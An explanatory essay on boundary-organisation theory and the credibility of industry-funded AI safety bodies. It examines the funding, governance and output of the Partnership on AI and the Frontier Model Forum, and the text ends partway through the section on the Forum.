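# Boundary organisations and the credibility of industry-funded bodies that set AI safety standards

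## What a boundary organisation is, and why both sides must trust it

A boundary organisation works between two groups, such as scientists and policymakers, and answers to both. It carries knowledge, requests and agreements between parties that do not fully trust each other, a task known as brokerage, and it can do so only while each party believes it is independent of the other. Sociologists of science developed the idea to explain government research offices and scientific advisers. It now applies to artificial intelligence because frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, fund some of the bodies that define safe practice. For example, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body, both fund and govern it. Governments and citizens have to decide how much of such a body's advice to believe, and they usually cannot check the technical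 part. Other industries have long faced the question of whether a body can stay neutral while one of the parties it serves funds it, and they have tried several answers.

### From boundary-work to boundary organisations

Philosophers have long tried to define what separates science from non-science. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) treats the separation as a practical problem that scientists themselves have to solve. By persuading others that their own work is science and a rival's is not, scientists gain intellectual authority and career opportunities, deny these to people they call pseudoscientists, and protect their research from political interference. Gieryn called this activity boundary-work. On this view, people draw and defend the line between science and politics, and move it when it suits them.

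The California Ocean Science Trust is a nonprofit corporation that supplies scientific advice on the state's coast and waters. *Supporting Scientific Advice through a Boundary Organization* (Kennedy, 2018) quotes a staff member who stressed the importance of "only reviewing the science, not the management or policy". The staff member was claiming authority over one part of a dispute and disclaiming the rest. An AI safety body that describes its output as purely technical does the same, so readers have reason to ask where the line between technical and policy questions runs and who drew it.

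If people draw the line, those on either side can also find ways to work across it. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied how they did so at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as its first director. Grinnell wanted evidence about how species form and spread. To get it, he needed amateur collectors, university administrators, hired field hands and members of naturalists' clubs, few of whom cared about his theories. He wrote strict instructions for collecting and labelling specimens so that professionals could use a bird collected by an amateur as data.

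Star and Griesemer defined a boundary object as something "plastic enough" to fit the needs of each group that uses it and "robust enough" to remain recognisably the same thing for all of them. It is loosely structured in common use and tightly structured when a single group uses it. They distinguished four types: repositories, ideal types, coincident boundaries and standardised forms. More broadly, they found that people can cooperate without consensus. A safety standard for AI models could work this way, with a developer's engineers reading it as a specification and a regulator reading it as a test of compliance, even while they disagree about how dangerous the models are.

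Such cooperation lasts while everybody consents to it. Guston (2000), in *Between Politics and Science*, objected that earlier writers had not explained what keeps the arrangement stable otherwise, and proposed that an organisation could do it. A boundary organisation in his sense takes the argument over where science ends and politics begins inside its own walls and settles it piece by piece, as daily work. Kennedy restates his three defining criteria:

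1. The organisation provides a space in which people can legitimately create and use boundary objects and "standardised packages", a term for boundary objects combined with common methods.
2. Principals and agents both take part, along with specialised or professional mediators.
3. The organisation sits on the frontier of two relatively distinct social worlds and has definite lines of responsibility and accountability to each.

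In economics, where the terms come from, an "agent" acts on behalf of a "principal" and must account to it. Principals delegate because they cannot do the job themselves, and for the same reason they have trouble telling whether the agent has done it well. John Wesley Powell, who directed the US Geological Survey, told a congressional commission in the 1880s that the law could not directly control scientific work because researchers had to keep modifying it. A regulator that wants to know how a frontier developer tests its models starts from much the same position.

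Delegation creates two problems, which Guston names with terms from insurance theory. Adverse selection means that the principal picks the wrong agent because it lacks information, as when the people keenest to buy health insurance are those most likely to fall ill. Moral hazard means that delegating gives the agent a reason to misbehave, as when fire insurance makes arson profitable. A principal can respond by monitoring the agent or by rewarding it for doing what the principal wants.

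Guston's own case is the Office of Technology Transfer at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. His essay *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (2000), in *Issues in Science and Technology*, explains that for some three decades after the Second World War, the federal government trusted scientists to be honest and assumed that basic research would lead to useful products more or less automatically. In the late 1970s, with the economy performing badly, members of Congress stopped assuming that products would follow. Laws passed in 1980 and 1986 moved rights in inventions from the government to research institutions and researchers, and new offices helped scientists patent and market their inventions. In principal-agent terms, Congress faced a moral hazard, because it could not see whether researchers were being productive, and it responded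 with an incentive.

The NIH office employs scientists, lawyers, and experts in marketing and licensing. Its typical product is a patent, which is useful to both principals for different reasons. People who evaluate research spending count patents, licences and royalties as signs that public money has produced something. The researcher gets extra laboratory resources, new connections and some personal income. Neither side has to adopt the other's idea of what research is for. Guston (1999), in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, concluded that the office steadies the boundary because it succeeds as an agent for both politicians and scientists.

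A sister body, the Office of Research Integrity, now monitors how universities investigate allegations of research misconduct. Philip Handler, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, had assured Congress that scientists handled misconduct "in an effective, democratic, and self-correcting mode", but Congress came to doubt it. The office's monitoring gives politicians some assurance and offers researchers some protection from politicians who would otherwise investigate them directly.

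The technology transfer case is limited as evidence in two ways. First, the NIH is wholly governmental, so the case shows a body that answers to two sides but not one that both sides fund. The scientists' influence over the office comes from their inventions, without which it would have nothing to license. Second, Guston counts a boundary organisation as successful if it satisfies both sets of principals, but both can be satisfied with an arrangement that serves a third group badly, such as patients who pay for a patented drug.

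### What each side has to believe

A body can please two principals only by producing work that both can use. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) divide usefulness into three judgements that an audience makes. Credibility is how far the audience believes that the technical claims are sound. Salience is how relevant the information is to a decision the audience faces at the time. Legitimacy is how fair those affected think the procedure is to them. Because all three are perceptions, one group may accept a report that another rejects. Their example is a state geological survey's study of an aquifer in the Great Plains. State officials might well trust it because the survey employs the best geologists in the state and other scientists have reviewed the work, while local landowners dismiss it on the grounds that the geologists do not know the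 conditions on their land.

Cash and colleagues compared water management in the Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, crop breeding and North Atlantic fisheries. They found that people ignore information that falls below a threshold on any of the three counts, however well it does on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that held little interest for the parties to the biodiversity convention, and those governments largely ignored the answers.

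Credibility, salience and legitimacy are hard to achieve together because improving one often weakens another. In conventional plant breeding programmes, for example, breeders kept farmers out because they feared that they could not standardise their field trials with farmers involved and that other scientists would then doubt the results. This protected the credibility of the research but reduced its salience, because the crops did not suit local environments and lacked qualities the farmers wanted, such as taste and the capacity to keep in storage. It also reduced the legitimacy of the research, since nobody had consulted the farmers. An international maize and wheat research centre has since tried several ways of involving farmers, though it was too early for Cash and colleagues to judge the effects.

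A body that writes AI safety standards faces the same choice. If company engineers help to draft the standard, it will probably fit the systems that companies actually build, but outsiders may suspect that the companies wrote it to suit themselves. Keeping the engineers out removes that suspicion but may make the standard less useful. Cash and colleagues admit that they have found no formula for the balance, and their advice on institutions consists of hypotheses from a handful of cases. Their first piece of advice is to make an organisation accountable to both sides, because it then has to take both sides' concerns into account.

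One of the fisheries cases shows that an unfair process can also be inaccurate. Before the cod stocks off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed, stock assessments used catch data from the offshore fleet but had no comparable way to include inshore fishermen's observations that their catches were falling. The inshore fishermen called the process unfair, and they also had better evidence about the fish. The advisory committee was closely tied to the federal fisheries department, and its critics thought it was as political as the department. The department later opened the assessments to more of the people concerned, and preliminary interviews suggested that both legitimacy and credibility had improved.

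### When companies are one of the sides

Guston had science and politics in mind, but other scholars have since applied the idea to other pairs. In a case close to the situation in AI, O'Mahony and Bechky studied foundations that stand between companies and open-source programmers, who write software that anyone may use and alter. Kennedy reports that their approach looks at whether an organisation fosters collaboration, preserves the competing interests of those involved and enrols people from opposing sides. By this definition, a boundary organisation need not involve science or government.

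In such a foundation the companies and the programmers are both principals, so company participation cannot by itself disqualify a body from the middle position. The foundation presumably keeps that position because each side can withdraw something the other wants. The programmers can withdraw their labour, and the companies can withdraw their money and their customers. The comparison with AI safety is awkward because the other side there is made up of the people who would bear the harm if a model did damage, which is almost everyone. They have no labour to withhold, and few of them know that the body exists. A government, a university, a civil society group or some other party has to stand in for them, and much depends on which one is chosen.

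A more basic objection is that there may be no boundary for these organisations to sit on. Kennedy notes the argument that science and politics are always intertwined, so nobody can separate them as the Ocean Science Trust's staff hoped to. Sheila Jasanoff's study of the scientific committees that advise US regulatory agencies, which Guston discusses, gives this argument some support. She found that policymaking became harder where scientists and officials insisted on a clean division and easier where they deliberately blurred it. Lemos and Kirchhoff, in *Boundary Organizations*, describe a general shift in emphasis from total separation towards a blurred boundary that still protects science from undue political influence and policy from excessive domination by science.

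Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, concedes most of this. He agrees that no unbridgeable chasm separates science from the rest, and he argues that boundary organisations are needed because the line is flexible, which may leave science politicised or politics presented as science. The objection seems to weaken the metaphor more than the practice. A developer and a regulator have different interests whether or not science and policy are separate, and a body that works between them can favour one of them. The critics do have a practical point about standards. A standard for acceptable risk from a model contains measurements, but it also contains a judgement about what other people should have to put up with, which testing cannot provide.

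### Other bodies that look similar

Several kinds of organisation do work that overlaps with that of a boundary organisation. A trade association answers to its members and speaks for them, as regulators expect. A formal standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), publishes standards that committees have agreed under fixed procedures. Adoption is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A self-regulatory organisation is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, in some industries under a government agency. An auditor examines an organisation against rules that somebody else wrote and gives an opinion that outsiders rely on. Third-party evaluators do similar work in AI, as outside organisations that test a developer's models or examine its safety practice. Many of the bodies now active in AI safety are convenors,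 which bring organisations together to agree on practice but have no power to compel them.

All these names describe an organisation's tasks and powers, whereas "boundary organisation" describes its relationships, so both kinds of name can apply to the same body. A self-regulatory organisation may qualify if it must truly answer to a government agency as well as to its members. A convenor that answers only to the participating companies does not meet Guston's third criterion, however scientific its staff, and in that respect is closer to a trade association.

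### Being neutral and looking neutral

Perceived neutrality is the belief, among the parties and outsiders, that a body favours no party. Structural independence consists of rules on money, appointments and publication that stop a funder from steering the body, whatever people believe about it. A body often has one without the other.

The California Ocean Science Trust seems to be accepted as neutral even though the state has a strong influence over its funding and choice of questions. State law authorised the Secretary of the Resources Agency to establish and fund the trust. The Secretary also sits on the Ocean Protection Council, which the trust advises, and the council and other state bodies choose the scientific needs on which the trust reports. Yet staff told Kennedy that they could act as a neutral facilitator with whom every party would engage, because they stick to scientific evidence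 and invite scientists, industry and community members to take part in drafting. Part of the evidence is the staff's own account, but Kennedy, who also interviewed policymakers and academics, treats the trust as a working example. Its neutrality depends on how it behaves, which a new director or an angry governor could presumably change.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, had the opposite problem in its early years. Its designers prioritised peer review and rigorous vetting of participants, which are at least part of what makes a body independent. Cash and colleagues recount that participants from developing countries still questioned the process because it included too few of their scientists and too little of their perspective. Safeguards against improper influence do little to reassure people who object to being excluded.

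Trust without safeguards is the more dangerous of the two conditions for the public. A body is captured when it serves one party instead of the several parties, or the public, it was meant to serve. A captured body does limited harm if everybody distrusts it, but it can do a great deal of harm while it keeps its old reputation, because outsiders then have little reason to investigate.

### Whether industry money destroys neutrality

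The case against industry funding is usually put as if it were obvious. It has several steps, and they are not equally strong:

1. A body needs money to go on working, and whoever can stop the money can shrink the body or close it.
2. The industry that pays has a stake in what the body finds.
3. The people who run the body know both of these things. Without any order from the payer, they will lean towards the questions, the wording and the timing that keep the money coming.
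4. The findings will therefore tend to favour the payer.
5. Outsiders mostly cannot check the findings for themselves, so they judge the body by outward signs, and one of the plainest signs is who pays.
6. Outsiders will therefore discount the findings, including the honest ones.

The second step matters more than people tend to notice, because private money threatens neutrality when the person who provides it stands to win or lose by the result. Annie Alexander, a sugar heiress, founded the Berkeley museum and picked its director, but this was less alarming than it might appear because she had little to gain from the recorded range of a bird. The third step is a claim about how people behave, so only evidence can show how large the effect is, or whether rules on tenure and publication can remove it. If a law or a long contract prevents payers from stopping the money at will, the first step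 fails and the third becomes much weaker.

The last two steps have stronger support and do not depend on the others. Cash and colleagues observe that people who cannot assess information themselves judge it "by proxy", from the process, the participants and the organisations involved, and discount it when they think interests have determined the result. Kennedy describes a case from the mid-2000s, when Californians were arguing over whether to leave parts of disused oil platforms in the sea as artificial reefs. The oil industry had incentives that justified paying for the research, but it lacked credibility because of those same incentives. Sport fishermen were also under suspicion, since the reefs would concentrate the fish, and university and government researchers relied on industry for access and support. No group could produce a study that the others would accept as entirely neutral,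 even if it falsified nothing.

Guston writes far more about accountability than about payment, but his account suggests a reply. Bodies do depend on those who keep them going, but a boundary organisation depends on two parties that want different things. If it leans towards one, it risks losing the other, and it cannot do its work with only one. Guston quotes Arie Rip, who thought research councils "relatively independent" of both the state and the scientific community because they had both as patrons. Guston himself contrasts boundary organisations, which get their stability from answering to opposed authorities at once, with organisations that seek stability by insulating themselves from outside authority. On this reasoning, a body answerable to both sides may take money from both, including industry, and the danger lies in depending on only one.

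One candidate for such an arrangement is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and is funded jointly by government and vehicle makers. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2000) includes it among five cases. The second party can also hold such an organisation to account without funding it. The Pacific ENSO Applications Center, which supplies El Niño forecasts to Pacific islands, is accountable to the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency through funding contracts. It is also accountable to local water managers and agencies, who, as Cash and colleagues point out, can stop working with it if the forecasts are of no value to them.

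The reply also has weaknesses. Several funders may all be on the same side. If ten AI developers contribute equal shares, no single company can dictate the standard, but all ten may still prefer a lenient one. The second principal must also be able to leave, and a regulator with few technical staff may find that it cannot do without the body it is supposed to hold to account. Guston himself notes that the extent to which scientists have captured research councils varies greatly between countries, so a second patron does not guarantee balance. The reply is also much stronger against the first four steps of the argument than against the last two. An outsider who sees a car maker's or an AI company's name on the list of funders may not check who else is on it.

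### Five questions to ask of any such body

An outsider can partly find out how far a body depends on one side. The same five questions apply to a research institute, an inspectorate, an auditor or a standards authority.

1. **Who pays, and who can stop paying?** The second half is the more telling. A company that makes a voluntary contribution each year can threaten to withhold the next one. A company that owes a levy under law cannot.
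2. **Who governs?** This covers who appoints and removes the directors, and whether any side has a majority or a veto. In the Great Plains a locally elected board hires and fires the managers of water districts, while state agencies and courts hold the same managers to state regulations, so neither level controls them alone.
3. **Who chooses what is studied?** A body can report truthfully on every question it takes up and still mislead, if a payer keeps the awkward questions off the list. The cod assessments went wrong at this stage, over whose observations counted as data.
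4. **Who decides what is published?** A payer may have the right to see a report early, to ask for changes, to delay it or to keep it private. These are very different powers, and the label "review" can cover all of them.
5. **What follows from an adverse finding?** A finding against a payer might lead to a fine, a delayed product, a public notice or nothing at all. It might also lead the payer to withdraw its money or its cooperation, in which case the finding costs the body more than it costs the company. If a body has never made an adverse finding, its record alone cannot show whether its members behave well or its staff have stopped looking.

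## Partnership on AI: technology companies pay, civil society shares the board

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit organisation in San Francisco that brings companies, universities and civil society groups together to write guidance on AI. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in September 2016, and Apple joined within months. The companies paid for its first years with multi-year grants, but they gave half the seats on its board to people from outside industry. The Partnership cannot make any member follow its guidance.

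### Why the founders shared the board

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, helped set up the Partnership and chaired its board until 2023. In the MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI*, he recalls that the founders wanted "a deep sense of a democratic process", with views balanced between civil society, industry, academia and philanthropy. He also argues that consulting civil society groups early lets developers deal with stereotyping and discrimination before these become part of a system. The foundation has a stake in the Partnership, since it funds it and one of the foundation's staff was the board's first vice-chair. The founders probably had another motive that Horvitz does not mention: many readers would have dismissed guidance from technology companies alone.

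The first board included people who later ran frontier developers. ProPublica's compilation of the organisation's tax filings, *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, lists Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, as directors for 2017. In May of that year nearly two dozen more members joined, including Intel, Salesforce and groups that work on privacy and human rights. According to the Centre for Internet and Society's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*, the Partnership planned working groups on best practice, and safety was one of its seven themes.

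### Who pays and who governs

Companies supplied 53 per cent of the Partnership on AI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy 47 per cent, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). In 2024 the Partnership took in $9.0 million, of which $8.4 million was contributions and most of the rest was rental income.

Each company that joins the Partnership on AI makes an annual contribution. The Partnership's *Transparency and Governance* describes the main corporate funding as general operating support, which companies may not earmark for a particular programme. A company therefore cannot use this money to pay for a particular study, but it can stop contributing by leaving.

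The Partnership on AI gets much of its money from a few large donors. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) reports total contributions of $33.3 million for 2020 to 2024. US charities must also calculate how much each private donor gave above 2 per cent of the charity's total support, which here is about $700,000 over the five years. These excess amounts totalled $15.0 million, so large donors gave at least 45 per cent of the contributions. The calculation does not separate companies from foundations.

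The early grants gave the Partnership some protection. It took in $17.7 million in 2017 and 2018 and spent only $3.8 million. It then ran a deficit in each of the next five years, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million, on ProPublica's figures. Some of this pattern may reflect accounting, because US charities usually record a multi-year pledge in the year the donor makes it. At the end of 2024, the Partnership's net assets equalled about ten months' spending. It could survive one large company leaving, but it would soon have to shrink if all of them left.

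The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from non-profit organisations. The 2024 tax return names 18 directors and, based on the affiliations in the Partnership's annual reports, nine come from each group if OpenAI counts as a company. However, the Partnership on AI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) lists OpenAI as one of the 74 civil society partners, alongside the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and UNICEF. OpenAI began as a non-profit, but by 2023 it was selling access to some of the most capable models in the world. The equal split means less if a frontier developer can be counted in either group.

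### Who decides what to study and publish

The board approves the overall research plan, but directors may not decide the substance or results of a project, even when its recommendations go against the founding companies' commercial interests. This presumably leaves the wording to the staff and the working groups. As written, the rule is a strong protection against company directors, though it restrains the non-profit directors just as much.

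The choice of topics is harder to judge. In October 2020 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives had just concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies. All four were founders or early funders of the Partnership. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) reports that the Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, said it had produced no research on how AI helps technology companies to concentrate power, and had formed no committee on the subject. The article adds that the Partnership did have a project on sharing AI's economic benefits more widely. An organisation with two years of programme work has to leave most subjects out, so the gap does not prove that anybody interfered, although it is the gap a sceptic would expect.

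Outsiders also had trouble tracing who influenced the Partnership's publications. VentureBeat found that the Partnership published its list of members but rarely disclosed which of them had contributed to a position paper.

The Partnership does not inspect its members, so it makes no adverse findings about them. It comes closest to imposing an obligation in its Synthetic Media Framework, a voluntary code for AI-generated images, audio and video. Organisations that sign up must write a case study of how they apply the code. The Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 16 of these, including studies from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the BBC. Because each organisation writes about itself, the studies are more likely to reveal practical difficulties than breaches.

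### Access Now resigns

Access Now, an international group that campaigns for digital rights, joined the Partnership in about 2019 and resigned in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had hoped to influence how companies behave but had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It did not think the Partnership had changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.

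Access Now also complained about what the Partnership produced. It wanted human rights impact assessments and "red lines", meaning uses of AI that nobody should permit, and it was campaigning for a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. The Partnership's members disagreed so deeply that the resulting documents were of no use to Access Now. That year, the Partnership had published an educational resource on facial recognition that took no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

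Some members of the Partnership sold facial recognition technology that other members wanted to ban. VentureBeat names Amazon and Microsoft among its best-known vendors, while the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members at the time, had led or supported bans. The Partnership had taken sides on other issues, notably opposing the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial, a market in which its founders were not prominent. A suspicious reader will conclude that it spoke up only where its funders had little business at stake. It is also possible that the members agreed about pretrial algorithms but not about facial recognition, in which case a body that works by consensus would have behaved the same way without any pressure.

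Lyons answered that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the Partnership decides case by case whether taking a stand is the best use of its position. As evidence of progress, she cited a deepfake detection challenge in which Facebook and Microsoft had taken part. She also thought that work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but she declined to name them. This evidence is weak, because a company can enter a research challenge without changing anything it sells, and outsiders cannot check a claim about unnamed companies.

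Access Now's letter mentions no board seat, but having one would have changed little. With half the votes, non-profit directors can probably block a strategy that favours the companies, but they cannot adopt one that the companies oppose. The rule against directors deciding the outcome of projects would also have prevented a non-profit director from ordering a stand on facial recognition. Above all, the board has no authority over the Partnership's members, so it could not have stopped Amazon from selling a product, or even made Amazon reply to Access Now.

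Other organisations' memberships ended more quietly. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members in 2020, but none is on the partner lists for 2023 or 2025. They may have left for similar reasons or let their membership lapse. Some companies, including Samsung, McKinsey and Inflection, are on the 2023 list but not the 2025 one. The ACLU stayed and by 2024 had a director on the board.

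### The guidance for foundation models

Three years after Lyons asked for time, the Partnership produced the document that bears most directly on frontier developers, its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that other people can adapt to many uses. In April 2023 the Partnership held a workshop on how to release such models safely. It set up a working group in July and published the guidance in October, days before the British government's AI Safety Summit. More than 50 organisations, including model providers, took part in the drafting.

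In its guidance, the Partnership sets out the risks of foundation models and asks providers to address them as they develop and release a model. The guidance covers several types of model and several ways of releasing them. The method of release matters because a developer can restrict or switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but cannot take back one it has published for anyone to download. The Partnership planned to refine its advice on openly available models during 2024.

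People from both industry and civil society praised the result. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, commended it as a framework for building and releasing models openly, which was Meta's own approach. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU called it a critical contribution to public discussion. Pineau was vice-chair of the Partnership's board and Bhandari belonged to its safety committee, so neither was an outsider. Their agreement is still some evidence of legitimacy, because the ACLU had no commercial reason to agree with Meta.

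There is much less evidence that the foundation model guidance changed what developers do. In its 2023 report, the Partnership on AI counts more than ten endorsements and three citations by partners in their own work, but it names no developer that changed its practice as a result. The Partnership evidently reports such changes when it has them, because the same report says that OpenAI had committed to its guidelines on the treatment of data workers, the people who label and check training data, while developing GPT-4. The foundation model guidance was only two months old at the end of 2023, so the lack of an example in that report would mean little on its own, but the accounts of safety work in later reports name no such developer either.

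In follow-up work in 2024, the Partnership and GitHub, a company that hosts software code, convened more than 50 experts on safeguards for open models. The Partnership then mapped the points at which developers and others could reduce the risks. It also compared the documentation that eight policy frameworks require of model providers. A 2025 progress report examined how providers were documenting the effects of their models after release, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology cited it. Governments may by now be reading this work more closely than companies are. The 2024 report lists citations by that institute and by several US departments and agencies, and regulators, unlike the Partnership, can make its recommendations mandatory.

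### What the Partnership does now

Safety is still one of the Partnership on AI's programmes, but it makes up a fairly small part of what the organisation publishes. In 2025 it also worked on the treatment of workers, AI-generated media, the use of demographic data, and the adoption of AI by ordinary businesses. In February 2026 it announced a forum on AI governance with the bank JPMorganChase, according to its *Announcements*. Its leadership has shifted in the same direction. In 2023 the chair came from Apple and one of the two vice-chairs from Meta, while the newest chair and vice-chairs come from the BBC's research arm, Capital One and the non-profit sector, as the Partnership announced.

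OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon remain partners. Anthropic and xAI, two of the leading frontier developers, are not on the 2025 list, although Anthropic's chief executive sat on the first board. The Partnership's 2025 report describes no new agreement among developers on how to test or release their most capable models, though the Partnership could still influence the developers that remain. Developers probably settle these questions elsewhere, including at the Frontier Model Forum, where they do not share the board with civil society.

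### How far it meets Guston's criteria

The Partnership meets Guston's first two criteria fairly easily. Its Synthetic Media Framework works as a boundary object because broadcasters can use it to decide how to label clips and developers can use it to decide what their software should disclose. Companies, academics and campaigners take part, and a staff of 28 mediates between them.

Guston's third criterion requires definite lines of accountability to each side. The Partnership is accountable to companies through their contributions and their half of the board. On the other side, it is most clearly accountable to the foundations, which supply nearly half its income and have held board seats. The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists a 2025 grant of $750,000 over about three years. The Partnership thus has two groups of patrons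 that want somewhat different things, as Guston's argument requires. It is less accountable to campaign groups, which can withdraw only their participation. When Access Now left, the Partnership carried on much as before.

The Partnership has also been unclear about whether it is part of civil society. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, attended the 2023 summit in Britain "to represent civil society", and when Partnership on AI (2026) announced a $500,000 grant from a group of philanthropic funders, it described itself as one of the civil society organisations receiving the money. Most of its partners come from civil society, but more than half of its income comes from companies. Groups that left because they could not influence those companies could reasonably object to the Partnership speaking for them.

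## Frontier Model Forum: a safety body paid for and governed by its members

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit association in which six companies that build highly capable AI models agree on safety practice and warn each other of threats. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Companies hold every seat on the Forum's board, but only half the seats on the board of the Partnership on AI, to which five of the six also belong.

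### Founding, mandates and members

The founders set four aims in their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. Three remain the Forum's mandates: to identify best practice and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments and others share information. The Forum later dropped the fourth, to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. Its work has also narrowed within the three mandates. The founders planned research on seeing what goes on inside a model and supervising systems that people find hard to check, but the Forum now concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on advanced cyberattacks.

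The founders opened membership to developers of frontier models, which they defined as models more capable than "the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition excluded every existing model. The Forum now counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can trail the leaders by up to a year and still be eligible. The Forum chose the looser definition to let in more companies that could contribute.

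In September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page also set out safety conditions for members. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. It must support outside evaluations and show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release. These conditions test whether a company has procedures, so a company could meet them even if its reviews had never delayed a release.

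In June 2026, executive director Chris Meserole listed the Forum's six members in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). They did not include xAI or any Chinese developer, so an agreement among all the members still leaves out several companies with very capable models.

### A trade association that does not lobby

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation under US tax law, the category for chambers of commerce, trade associations and other business leagues. A business league exists to promote its members' common business interests and may lobby without limit in support of them, but it may not distribute profits to its members. The Partnership on AI is a charity, so it has to serve the public and may lobby only a little.

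The Forum has chosen not to use this freedom. On its governance page, *Our mission*, it promises to provide public benefits and not to lobby. In its tax return for the year to June 2024, reproduced on the website Siviq, it indicated that it had spent no more than $2,000 on lobbying. However, the members could reverse this policy, and it does not stop them from lobbying separately. Four of the six directors named in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) work for their companies in policy or in public or global affairs, so dealing with governments is presumably a large part of their jobs.

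It is also hard for the Forum to inform policymakers without lobbying them. Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures, but he then advised policymakers to strengthen existing voluntary channels for sharing information, including the Forum's own, instead of creating new ones. He also pressed for action on adversarial distillation, in which a developer breaks a rival's terms of service by training a model on the outputs of the rival's stronger one. He argued that the copy gains the capabilities without the safeguards, so malicious users can exploit it freely. That is a real security concern, but distillation also lets competitors copy what the members sell. Both recommendations may be sound, but they are also what one would expect from a trade association.

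### Who pays and who governs

Members' fees made up $2,000,000 of the Frontier Model Forum's $2,001,096 income in the year to June 2024. Its annual report lists operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025, about a third of what the Partnership took in during 2024. These totals are consistent with a flat fee of $500,000 per member, with four members paying in 2024 and six in 2025, but the Forum may divide the cost differently.

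Each company that joins must commit to at least three years of financial support. Until that commitment ends, the staff have some protection, because a member that dislikes a report cannot respond by cancelling its next payment. If the founders accepted the same condition, their three years ended in the summer of 2026, and any of them could now leave, which would cut the Forum's income by about a sixth. The Forum had limited reserves in June 2024. Its net assets of $975,000 would have covered about eleven months' spending at that year's rate, but half of its total assets were payments it had not yet received.

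The Forum began with very few staff. Meserole started in October 2023, and the first employee under him joined in March 2024. In its first financial year the Forum spent $402,000 on salaries and benefits and about half that amount on lawyers. A body this small has to rely on its members' engineers for much of its technical knowledge, which may make it as dependent on the companies as their fees do.

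Each voting member appoints one director. On its tax return, the Forum describes four of its five voting directors as independent, but on this form "independent" means roughly that the organisation does not employ them or do business with them. All four represented member companies, and the fifth was apparently Meserole.

In July 2023 the founders promised to set up an advisory board "over the coming months", with people of diverse backgrounds, to help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. In September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's governance page, *Our mission*, still described the board in the future tense, as a global group of leaders from academia, civil society and elsewhere who would "inform" the work. By September 2026 the Forum had deleted that sentence. The annual report lists the six company directors and no advisers.

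The advisory board most likely never met. Even if it had, it could only have advised, because the founders never offered it a vote on the budget, the director or the publications. Its members could still have resigned in public, as Access Now did from the Partnership. The threat of such a resignation gives even an adviser without a vote some influence, but the Forum has nobody who could make it.

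### How the members agree on practice

The staff run workstreams on biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems and, more recently, nuclear risks. They also run one on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage the most severe risks. Most of this work concerns what criminals, terrorists or hostile states might do with a model. Less of it concerns the companies' own conduct, although some covers models that act autonomously.

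The Forum's work on biology shows most clearly how its meetings lead to publications. It holds bi-monthly working groups where biosafety experts from inside and outside the member companies discuss how an attacker might use a model, how to test for this, and which safeguards to apply. These meetings contributed to three short papers, called issue briefs. The first, published in December 2024, classified biological safety tests. The second, in March 2025, covered what developers should disclose about the results. The third, in May 2025, described an "emerging industry consensus" on how capable a model must be in biology before it needs further assessment or stronger safeguards.

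In the March brief, the Forum proposes three tiers of information, based on preliminary thinking across its member firms. Some information would be for everyone, some for trusted experts only, and some companies would keep to themselves. Companies have a good reason to restrict some information, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous experiment could assist an attacker. They also have a commercial reason to withhold embarrassing results, and an outsider who never sees a result cannot tell which reason applied.

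For frontier frameworks, the Forum first published issue briefs on what a framework should contain and then longer technical reports on how to carry it out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) applies the same approach to cyberattacks. A developer following it works through four steps:

1. It identifies the harms it is trying to prevent, such as an attack on a power grid.
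2. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of skill that trigger closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards.
3. It tests the model to find out whether it has reached a threshold.
4. If the model could enable serious harm without further safeguards, the developer adds them.

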